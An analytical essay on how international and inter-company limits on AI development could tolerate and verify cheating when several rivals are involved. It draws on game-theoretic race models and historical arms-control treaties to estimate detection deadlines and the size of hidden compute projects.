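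Even public calls for a slowdown might carry some legal risk, because customers could sue and argue that the companies had in effect agreed to hold back their products. A government-imposed limit would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making promises to each other. It would also bring penalties for cheating, which the companies cannot impose on each other. The difficulty is political, and ABC News lists President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

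The last objection is that slowing American companies would give up the national lead. If all of them took 126 days longer and China lost no time, a six-month lead would shrink to less than two months, short of the three-month reserve in the earlier example. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap would put China ahead. A domestic rule can therefore solve the problem between the companies but use up the lead their government needs to tolerate cheating abroad.

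Advocates of slowing down have several replies:

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that China would slow down too, because it would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. For the six-month lead to stay above the reserve after a 126-day delay, Chinese developers would have to lose about five weeks.
- Parrack argues that a steadier pace may cost little or nothing. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already cost OpenAI weeks to months, and slower development would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.
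- Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China, according to Mowshowitz, and thinks that the United States is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions.

The first reply looks strong for a delay of a few months, since five weeks is a modest loss for China. The second is plausible but rests largely on one company's bad year. None of the replies shows that the United States could slow down alone for the year or two that Amodei wants and still have a reserve.

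For a delay that long, the United States would probably need China to slow down as well, which is Amodei's third step. According to ABC News, Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. He ranks testing models before release as harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself as harder still. Amodei thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is more likely true for a government six months ahead of its rival than for a company one month ahead.

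## How one suspected violation changes what the others do

If a leader has only one rival and finds signs of a covert project, it knows whom to confront and can decide alone how to respond. If the agreement has several parties, the leader may not know who is responsible. It may also need help responding, while the other parties reconsider whether to keep to the limits themselves.

Research on verification offers little guidance on how to respond to a suspected violation. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, covers only detection. In Gan's two-country model of a pause, the time left to act on a secret advance is the time the cheat needs to catch up, minus any delay in acting. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries as long as they have at least 6.9 months to act. The catch-up time starts at 12 months and shrinks, so the agreement can last almost 19 months if there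 is no delay. If the leader needed three months to organise a response, interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that the agreement would last only about seven months.

### Finding out who did it

Some evidence shows that a covert project exists without showing whose it is. Inspectors might trace missing chips to a trading company that supplies several governments, or find rented servers doing forbidden work for an anonymous customer.

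In an invented example, the leader knows that one party has cheated and at first considers every suspect equally likely. It wants to be 90 percent sure before it accuses anyone. Each month it gets one new piece of evidence, which is three times as likely if the real culprit cheated as if any other suspect did. After two months, the leader considers the culprit nine times as likely to be guilty as each of the others. With two suspects, that makes it 90 percent sure, but with five it is only 69 percent sure and needs four months of evidence to pass 90 percent.

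The table below adds this delay to the original case, in which the leader had an 8-month lead, a 3-month reserve and 20 months to detect the cheating. The harm from the delay depends on how fast the covert project works during the investigation.

| Number of suspects | Months needed to identify the cheat | Deadline for detection if the closing rate stays at 0.25 | Deadline for detection if the closing rate rises to 1 during the investigation |
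|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 2 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 3 | 17 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 4 | 16 months | 4 months |

The last column is a worst case. A cheater that learned of the investigation might rush to finish, but a fourfold increase in speed would probably expose it. A cheater could also lengthen the investigation without doing any extra research, by planting evidence against someone else.

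The leader could avoid the delay by restarting its own research at once, since that doesn't require identifying a suspect, as sanctions or a special inspection would. But restarting would break limits that several innocent parties are still keeping, and they would have to decide whether the leader was responding to a violation or using one as an excuse.

### Who pays for the response

Punishing a cheat benefits every party that wants the limits to survive, but only those that punish it give something up. Suppose four parties could each cut trade with the cheat. Each party that does so loses 3 units and produces a benefit of 1 unit for all four. If all four join, each gains 4 and loses 3, so everyone is better off. But a party that stays out while the other three act gains 3 and loses nothing. Each would rather leave the punishment to the others, but if all four do, nobody punishes the cheat.

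The leader can try to persuade the others to impose sanctions, but this takes time. If sanctions need three of the four governments to be effective, and the four take 1, 2, 4 and 7 months to decide, sanctions start after 4 months. Suppose the leader has already spent 4 months identifying the cheat among five suspects. At a closing rate of 0.25, the two delays add 2 months to the reserve and shorten the deadline for detection from 20 months to 12. Acting alone would be quicker, but the leader would bear the whole cost of the sanctions, and the cheat could still trade with everyone else.

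Gan cites the political scientists Axelrod and Keohane, who argue that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and their shared stake is large. An agreement with many members can still meet the first condition if only a few of them have to punish violations. The few governments whose companies dominate chip production could do a lot of damage to a covert project without waiting for the other members. They could also agree on the penalty in advance, before anyone knows who will bear the burden.

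### How one violation can empty an agreement

The remaining parties also have to decide whether to stay. In another invented example, an agreement has one cheat and four other parties, A, B, C and D. A leaves once one party has broken the limits, B once two have, C once three have, and D once four have. A party that leaves stops observing the limits, so the rest count it as one more violator.

The cheat's violation is enough to make A leave. That makes two violators, so B leaves. With three violators, C leaves, and then D does too. If B's threshold is 3 instead of 2, A still leaves, but two violators are too few to make B, C or D leave.

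| Thresholds of A, B, C and D | Average threshold | Parties that leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

The number of members a group loses therefore depends on the spread of their tolerances as well as the average. Two groups have the same average but lose different numbers of members, and the group with the lowest average loses nobody because none of its members leaves after a single violation. Evenly spaced tolerances are the most dangerous here because each departure is just enough to cause the next.

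A leader that wants to stop the chain of departures should start with the party closest to leaving. In the original group, raising A's threshold by one would keep all four parties in the agreement. The same concession to B would keep three, to C two, and to D one. To raise A's threshold, the leader might offer to share intelligence about the cheat, or promise to help A if the cheat catches up.

It is harder to know whom to reassure. A party with a rival close behind it will probably leave the agreement sooner than one with a long lead, but governments may not agree on how close their rivals are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments will probably disagree about who is gaining strength from it. Two governments in the same position could therefore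 have different thresholds for leaving, and might not know each other's.

The example treats all departures alike, although the others would be far more alarmed if the United States or China left than if a small state did. It also assumes that parties either keep the limits or leave, but the naval treaties between the world wars had release clauses that let a party exceed some limits and remain a member. Even a false alarm could start the same chain if A believed it.

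### How people respond to a rival's unsafe choice

The chain depends on parties answering a violation with one of their own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports similar behaviour in a game. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

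The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize but risked a setback that would wipe out the winnings. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

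The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 80 to 90 percent. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. It was barely significant when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). It also appeared only among players who had just played safe. Among those who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction.

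The experiment gives some support to the idea that violations lead to more violations. But participants saw exactly what their opponent had done, while a government may only suspect a violation. Each race also had just two participants, so the results cannot show whether a third or fourth participant would have made people less careful.

### The number of competitors in race models

Theoretical models can vary the number of competitors, but they describe races without an agreement. This makes them more useful for understanding what parties would face if an agreement collapsed than for deciding how much cheating to tolerate while it holds.

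Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level, so a winner that took no precautions would certainly cause one.

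How much the teams cut corners also depends on μ and enmity (e). A high μ means that skill matters more than taking risks. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Low μ (1), two teams | Low μ (1), five teams | High μ (5), two teams | High μ (5), five teams |
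|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When skill matters little, going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely, whatever the teams know. When skill matters a lot, the effect depends on what they know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At this enmity, five such teams are safer than two once μ, the importance of skill, exceeds about 3.8. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all take full precautions as long as μ is at least the enmity, e, times the number of teams. With a μ of 5, up to ten teams could compete at this enmity without any risk of disaster.

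When every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams add danger because they make a close runner-up more likely. A newcomer weaker than the runner-up wouldn't change the leader's safety level, just as a distant rival often doesn't change the leader's deadline for detecting cheating.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the formula for this case. When μ is smaller than e, the chance of disaster with n teams is

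1 − μ ÷ (e × (n + 1)).

Going from two teams to five doubles n + 1, so halving the enmity would cancel the added danger. Bova and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce the effective enmity by pledging part of any enormous profits to good causes, because losing the race would then be less bad for them.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that choose how much computing power to put into research. A catastrophe at any company would ruin them all, but each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With more companies, that share shrinks and each has more competitors to take the commercial prize from. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the change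 is more informative than the percentages.

That version keeps the industry's total danger the same at a given research share, however many companies there are. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race peaks at three companies, and each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and the number of companies would no longer affect the pace. Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed.

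Other work finds a weaker effect or none. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that would harm every player equally, whoever caused it. This shared harm cancels out of each player's decision about whether to race, even with more than two players. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated populations of 100 to 1,024 developers who raced each other in pairs. It made little difference whether each developer raced four neighbours, eight, or everyone, but unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had far more competitors than the rest.

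In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play a version of the experimental game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence about governments.

Together, these models give some reason to expect racing to become more dangerous as competitors are added, especially when the newcomers are close to the front, but they do not support a general rule that each extra competitor makes all the others less careful.

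### Combining against a cheat

Extra parties can also make cheating less attractive, because more of them can respond to it. Suppose that any one state could stop a cheat from gaining a decisive advantage by restarting its research in time, and that a state on its own has a 50 percent chance of restarting in time. With four states acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 percent. States might free-ride by waiting for each other to act, which would lower this chance. But even if waiting cut each state's chance to 16 percent, the four together would still do as well as one state on its own.

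Capable partners that can restart their own development protect the world from domination by a cheater more than they protect the leader's position. If a near-peer restarted first and overtook everyone, the cheater would have failed, but the leader would still have lost its lead. A leader that mainly fears the cheater can therefore tolerate more cheating when it has capable partners, but a leader determined to stay ahead may not be able to.

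A small secret gain is also less likely to be decisive when several others are close behind. In Gan's race model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against any one rival by about 1.08. If the same rule applied to states, one that secretly gained 3 months on a single equal rival would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. Against four equal rivals, the same gain would raise its chance from 20 to 24 percent, so the benefit of cheating would be about a third smaller. In Gan's earlier example of deterrence, if the extra payoff from cheating were a third smaller, the chance of timely detection needed for deterrence would fall from 32 percent to about 24 percent.

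Near-peers may also steal whatever the cheat has gained. Rendall and colleagues mention an argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and a cheat with several capable rivals faces more spies. The main reason for doubt, which they also describe, is that one state could gain a decisive advantage very quickly in an intelligence explosion, so a 3-month head start might be enough against four rivals as well as one.

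Partners would probably help more by withholding trade than by doing research. The other six G7 members' chips would barely speed up American research, but a cheater cut off from several economies would have fewer places to buy what it needed.

Pressure can help bring about an agreement as well as enforce one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" if needed to get an agreement that binds both countries. If throttling meant restricting trade, the threat would be stronger with other countries behind it, because China could not simply turn to another supplier.

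But China might see a coalition formed to punish cheating as an attempt to keep it in second place. If China expected the pressure to continue even when it complied, it would have less to lose by cheating. The coalition would have to make clear that the pressure would end once China kept to the limits. It would also have to offer China some chance of taking the lead, which is difficult for the United States because its tolerance for undetected cheating depends on keeping its lead.

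## What earlier arms treaties did about third states

Governments that limited battleships, tanks and missiles often had to deal with more than one rival. Some states stayed outside the treaty and built weapons without its limits. Others hosted work the treaty banned, belonged to one side's alliance, or were dangerous rivals in their own right. The rules negotiators wrote for these states, and how well they held up, are the nearest thing to evidence about an AI agreement with several parties.

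### Ratios and release clauses at sea

In February 1922 five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended a race to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty limited replacement ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The first three limits give the well-known 5:5:3 ratio.

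The ratio gave the two largest navies some protection against a combination of smaller ones. Japan and France together would have had 490,000 tons, one large battleship less than either Britain or the United States. But Japan had been Britain's ally since 1902, and the two together would have had 840,000 tons to America's 525,000. The United States feared this pairing most and wanted the alliance to end. It could accept 5:5:3 partly because a separate agreement, the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, replaced the alliance.

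The Washington treaty also covered dealings with outsiders. Shipyards in a member country could not build a non-member any warship that exceeded the treaty's size limits, and its government had to report each contract. Members could not sell or give their own warships to foreign navies. If a member went to war, it could not take over a ship that its yards were building for another country.

The 1922 treaty did not limit the total numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on ceilings in London in 1930, but France and Italy did not accept them, and Britain worried about what they might build. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* therefore includes a release clause, Article 21. If a party thought that an outsider's new ships had materially affected its security, it could announce an increase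 in its own tonnage and go ahead without proof or permission. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. The United States "very reluctantly" did the same, according to The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), and Japan followed. Japan's destroyer limit was about 70 percent of Britain's, which entitled it to another 28,000 tons, but it did not have enough old destroyers to use the whole allowance. According to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, it kept 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines instead, although the clause allowed matching increases only in the category Britain had named.

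In December Britain decided to keep some old cruisers as well. The navy minister, Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that no power would want to scrap serviceable ships while the international situation was getting worse (Hansard (1936)), a much broader reason than shipbuilding by a state outside the treaty. Japan then prepared to invoke the clause in its own right to cover its submarines. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American reply, which accepted Japan as "sole judge" of what its security required, as long as it used Article 21.

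These departures did little harm, because the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, which was also the deadline for disposing of the surplus ships. But Britain's decision to keep 40,000 tons of destroyers had led the other two navies to keep surplus ships too, bringing the total to about 107,000 tons. All three did this without leaving the treaty or having to show that an outside state posed a threat.

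### What the parties did about Japan's silence

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, after the others refused its demand for equality. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without Japan in March. The terms, given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited the size of each ship but no longer capped total tonnage. Battleships could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 14 inches.

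Two provisions dealt with a state that stayed out. If any of the Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches automatically, as it later did. Article 25 covered larger surprises. If a non-party authorised, built or bought a ship above the limits, any party could depart from them as far as its security required, but it had to follow a procedure:

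1. It notified the others of the exact departure it proposed and the reasons for it.
2. All the parties consulted, with the aim of keeping departures to a minimum.
3. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to depart, unless they had agreed otherwise.

British officials hoped never to use this clause. According to a 1937 telegram published by the U.S. State Department, they planned to warn Japan against building anything that would make others invoke it and so "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

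Unlike the 1930 clause, Article 25 depended on a fact about the outsider, which Japan was hiding. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its battleship plans, and a week later Japan refused to give them (Hansard (1938)). Japan called the request unfair because the request implied that it was violating treaties it had not signed, but it offered to discuss limits on total tonnage (Papers Past's *Details Refused*). It also said that a weaker navy needed secrecy (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*).

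The three governments disagreed about what Japan's refusal to share information proved. At a meeting in London, the French representative said that France could not be certain Japan was building oversized ships, and asked the others to consider how the first departure from the limits would affect countries still keeping them (Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" but argued that the refusal itself affected American security (Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). A few days later, he suggested that the notes exchanged by the treaty's members should say Japan's silence left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports of oversized ships (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the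 United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

Hull's argument prevailed. On 30 June the three powers raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, and Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany, with which it had a separate naval treaty (Hansard (1938)). Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being.

The suspicion was correct, but the estimates were far too low. According to a NavWeaps history of the intelligence, the British, French and German attachés in Tokyo all expected ships of about 45,000 tons. The battleship Yamato and its sister ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, which the Japanese navy called a special type of 16-inch gun to hide their size. In February 1944 American experts estimated at least 60,000 tons from a reconnaissance photograph, but in August the US naval intelligence weekly still listed the Yamato at 40,000.

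The 1936 clause let three countries respond to an outsider together, under a new common limit, when each might otherwise have abandoned limits altogether, but it did not restrain the outsider. It also shows how a government can treat a state's secrecy as sufficient evidence against it, which may be the only workable rule when that state has no duty to admit inspectors.

### Germany's bases in the Soviet Union

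The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having military aircraft, tanks or poison gas. The Allies feared another German attack, and their inspectors worked inside Germany until January 1927. The treaty also forbade Germany to send military missions to other countries, because negotiators had foreseen that it might do military work abroad. But the Soviet Union had not signed the treaty, and the inspectors had no right to go there.

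The German and Soviet armed forces set up four joint bases on Soviet territory. They opened a flying school at Lipetsk, then a tank school near Kazan and two sites for chemical weapons (War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*). Engineers at the bases took apart American, British and French equipment to learn how it worked. In return, the Soviet Union received German technology, capital for its arms industry and training for thousands of its officers (Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*). The bases closed in 1933, when Hitler decided he no longer needed them.

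Fewer than a thousand Germans took part in the training, according to Military History Now's *Partners in Arms* (2021). Even so, the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance that laid groundwork* says that Germany could not have built an army of nearly 4 million in six years without the partnership. That is a strong claim, since the army was built mostly with German money and in German factories. It is easier to believe that a few hundred people came home knowing how to fly aircraft, fight in tanks and design both, and that they could teach the rest.

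In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed part of the secret military cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union, including an aircraft factory that the German company Junkers had run near Moscow. The German government fell, but the Allied inspectors still left on schedule a few weeks later, and the military partnership then grew rapidly. The historian Ian Johnson says that how much people knew at the time is one of the most surprising findings of his research. Better detection would not have changed the Allies' response, because by then they wanted better relations with Germany and had little desire for a confrontation.

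### Compensation for British and French missiles

The Soviet Union faced three nuclear powers in the Western alliance but negotiated only with the United States. On 17 May 1972, shortly before the two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles, the Soviet delegation formally stated that the Soviet Union would accept a total of 50 missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its allies together. The United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies built more than that, the Soviet Union claimed the right to add the same number.

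The American delegation replied a week later that it did not accept the reasoning. The agreement did not mention British or French forces, but it allowed the Soviet Union 62 submarines and 950 launchers, compared with 44 and 710 for the United States. The difference of 240 launchers was larger than the whole British and French force. Soviet officials could regard the difference as compensation, while American officials defended it by citing their lead in bombers and multiple-warhead missiles, which the agreement did not limit.

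Congress asked for equal limits in any later treaty, and in November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to a combined 2,400 missiles and bombers, with no allowance for allies' weapons.

The Soviet Union made the demand again in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 such missiles in Europe, as many as Britain and France had together, if the United States deployed none. The Reagan administration refused. It argued that the British and French forces belonged to independent countries, which kept them for their own defense, and that it had no authority to bargain them away. It added that a state with the right to match all the others combined would be stronger than any one of them. Soviet negotiators left the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

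Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French forces in 1986, and the treaty of December 1987 eliminated only American and Soviet missiles. He could safely do so because the Soviet Union had about 40,000 warheads, and the British and French forces made little difference to whether it could retaliate. The last obstacle was a set of 72 West German missiles that carried American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the superpowers had eliminated their own intermediate-range missiles, so the treaty did not have to include any ally's weapons.

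The issue has outlived the treaty. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, reports that Russia wants future agreements to include British and French nuclear forces.

### The United States between Russia and China

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but according to Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, the Trump administration declared the treaty over. Brookings expects no formal treaty in the short to medium term. China, which has never accepted limits on its arsenal, had about 200 warheads in 2020 and has about 600 now. The US Department of Defense thinks China could have 1,000 by 2030.

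Adding China to a treaty of the old kind raises a problem of simple arithmetic. If three states each had 1,550 warheads, each would face 3,100 in the hands of the other two. The United States could match both by having 3,100 itself, but Russia would then face 4,650. No other choice of numbers helps. Suppose that states with a, b and c warheads want protection against the other two combined. The first two can both have it only if

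a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c.

If three states have a, b and c warheads, and the first two each require at least as many as the other two states combined, then a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2c, so the third state must have no warheads. Parity can satisfy two states, but if three states all have warheads, at most one can have as many as the other two combined.

Brookings argues that, politically, the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each equal it, and that Russia and China will not accept a combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France. It therefore recommends transparency instead of binding ceilings, with states exchanging data, declaring their plans and adopting voluntary benchmarks.

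Others still want a treaty with numerical limits. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, proposes that the United States first deploy another 25 to 50 warheads on existing missiles, to give Russia and China a reason to negotiate equal limits for all three countries. Since 50 warheads is about 3 percent of the New START limit, Cooper evidently does not think the United States must match both rivals together. Cooper also notes that the depth and durability of the Russian-Chinese partnership remain open to debate.

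Perkovich doubts that an American build-up would work. American officials think they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time and defeat both if deterrence fails, while each rival has only to deter the United States and its allies. But supporters of a build-up have not explained what would stop Russia and China from building up too. Perkovich proposes that the United States offer China talks on trading limits on missile defences for limits on missiles.

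This disagreement is largely about what the weapons are for. If the United States only needs enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, it may be tolerable for its two rivals together to have twice as many, provided its submarines stay hidden. If it needs to destroy both rivals' forces, each Chinese silo increases the number of warheads it needs. Equal ceilings could therefore be enough for retaliation, but not for destroying both rivals' forces.

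Separate deals might avoid the difficulty of setting limits that suit the United States, Russia and China at once. *Toward trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) lists designs that include unequal limits, a freeze at current levels and a single cap, and concludes that none is likely to satisfy all three states without side deals. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report from the same year suggested a new US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons alongside other measures, including a US-Chinese agreement to stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons. American intelligence had judged China's stock of these materials too small for it to rival the United States in warheads, so stopping production would have capped China's arsenal without a numerical limit.

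### Which rules could work for AI

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Where governments used it | What went wrong | Prospects for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratios | Washington, 1922 | Japan resented its lower rank and left | Possible for chips, weak for models |
| Counting allies together | Soviet demands, 1972 and 1982 | The United States refused | Affordable, if the allies agree |
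| Release clause | London, 1930 and 1936 | Loose or unprovable triggers | Good, if faster and written in advance |
| Ban on work for or by outsiders | Washington, 1922; Versailles, 1919 | A non-party hosted Germany | Good where the host also agrees |
| Separate bilateral deals | Britain and Germany, 1935–39 | Each deal depended on the others | Good, with different limits for each rival |

A ratio of chips would protect an AI leader less than the same ratio of ships protects a naval leader. Under the square-root rule from earlier sections, a state with three-fifths of the leader's chips would do research at 77 percent of the leader's speed. Holding it to 60 percent would require a ratio of about 5:1.8. If two states each had three-fifths of the leader's chips and pooled them, they would work about 10 percent faster than the leader. China would also have the same reason to object that Japan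 had, because a ratio would formally rank it second.

Counting allies would be easier than in 1972. British and French launchers then equaled 22 percent of the American submarine force, while the other six G7 members had about 7 percent as many AI chips as the United States in October 2025. If China added as many chips as those six had, its research would speed up by about 16 percent. The same speedup for the covert project in the original invented case would cut the leader's deadline for detection from 20 months to about 17. That might be a reasonable concession for an agreement, though the G7 members might prefer to make their own promises, as Kohl did.

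Release clauses look even more useful, because they let a party respond to an outsider without destroying the agreement. In the earlier hypothetical example, a non-party with 5 percent of the leader's chips, starting 8 months behind, needed 22 months to use up the margin of a leader that had stopped. It would need 40 months if a release clause let the leader resume at a tenth of its normal pace. The danger is that every other party would claim the same right, as the navies did in 1936, and all of them would lose part of the safety benefit.

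The naval procedure was also slow, taking just over four and a half months from Japan's refusal to the new limit. This hardly mattered when a battleship took about four years to build. But an AI leader would lose 3.4 months of its lead in that time to the faster rival in the earlier example, which gained 0.75 months each month. The automatic rise to 16-inch guns is a better model, because the parties had agreed in advance what would happen and when. An AI agreement could likewise fix the permitted response and treat a refusal to disclose large data centres as grounds for using it.

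The ban on helping outsiders would translate directly into rules against training oversized models for them or selling them model weights. The German case suggests that a ban on a party's own work abroad also needs the host country's cooperation. Bilateral deals could secure that cooperation from countries that make or rent out chips, even if those countries never joined the main agreement. Such deals would also let inspectors watch the most dangerous rival more closely. A cutoff in chip production would be the nearest equivalent to Carnegie's proposal on uranium and plutonium, although better algorithms would keep increasing what existing chips could do.

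The comparison with weapons fails in several ways. Inspectors can count warheads and launchers, yet American analysts still misjudged a battleship's size by more than 20,000 tons. A count of chips leaves out algorithms and stolen models, which can help a rival advance without any more chips. However, an AI leader has less reason to worry about its rivals' combined total. Russia and China could both fire at the United States without coordinating, so their warheads add up. The efforts of two AI rivals don't add up this way if they work separately, and even if two equal rivals merged, they would work only about 1.4 times as fast as one.

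AI differs most from nuclear weapons when rivals are at parity. Two nuclear powers with equal arsenals can each tolerate the other secretly adding 50 warheads, because both can still retaliate. An AI leader that accepted parity would have no lead to hold as a reserve against cheating. If a small advantage could grow by speeding up further research, the former leader would have to detect cheating almost at once.

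## What verification would have to find, and how soon

A leader's margin determines four requirements for a verification system: the smallest violation it must find, how likely it must be to find it, how quickly it must do so, and which countries it must cover. Extra competitors make only some of these requirements stricter. The table shows what changes when the leader faces two rivals instead of the one in the original case.

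| Added competitor | Smallest violation to find | Detection probability | Time allowed | Countries to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rival at the same distance | Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged | One more |
| Separate rival, nearer | Smaller | Higher | Shorter | One more |
| Partner for the existing rival | Smaller in each country | Unchanged | Shorter | One more |
| Non-party that hosts the rival's work | Unchanged | Unchanged, but harder to achieve | Shorter if it adds chips | The host and its chip suppliers |
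| State far behind | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | One more, with light checks |

### How small a project can matter

A hidden project matters if it can use up the leader's margin before the agreement ends. In the original case the margin was 5 months. Over a five-year agreement, a project could use that up by gaining 5 ÷ 60 = 0.083 months of lead per month. If the leader has stopped its research, the project must therefore work at 8.3 percent of the leader's normal speed. Under the square-root rule, that takes

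0.083² ≈ 0.7 percent

of the leader's research chips. The nearer rival, which has only 2 months to gain, needs 0.1 percent. Its margin is two-fifths as large, but the smallest project that matters is only about a sixth as large.

Suppose the leader has 1 million H100-equivalents in research, a made-up but plausible figure for a large AI company. Inspectors would then have to find a project of about 6,900 H100-equivalents in the original rival's territory and one of 1,100 in the nearer rival's. If the original rival split its hidden project equally with two partner countries, inspectors would be looking for only 2,300 H100-equivalents in each country.

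Inspectors would have several times larger projects to look for if the agreement let both sides work at a tenth of the leader's normal pace instead of stopping research. If the rival added its hidden chips to its permitted research, the original rival would have to hide about 24,000 H100-equivalents to use up the margin in five years, and the nearer rival about 7,800.

These figures are rough because they apply the square-root rule to very large differences in computing power. They also leave out stolen models.

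### What monitors could find today

*How to Catch a GPU* divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are outside it. According to the paper, the search for hidden chips will probably fail first as violations come to require less computing power.

Sites that nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings. This limit is based on a single test, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four that were smaller. According to the paper, a state that deliberately conceals a site might be able to hide one with anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would probably be difficult to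 hide.

The next table compares these limits with the time a project of each size would need, again for a leader that has stopped and has 1 million H100-equivalents in research.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | If not concealed | If concealed | Deadline, original rival | Deadline, nearer rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still | 13 years | 5 years |
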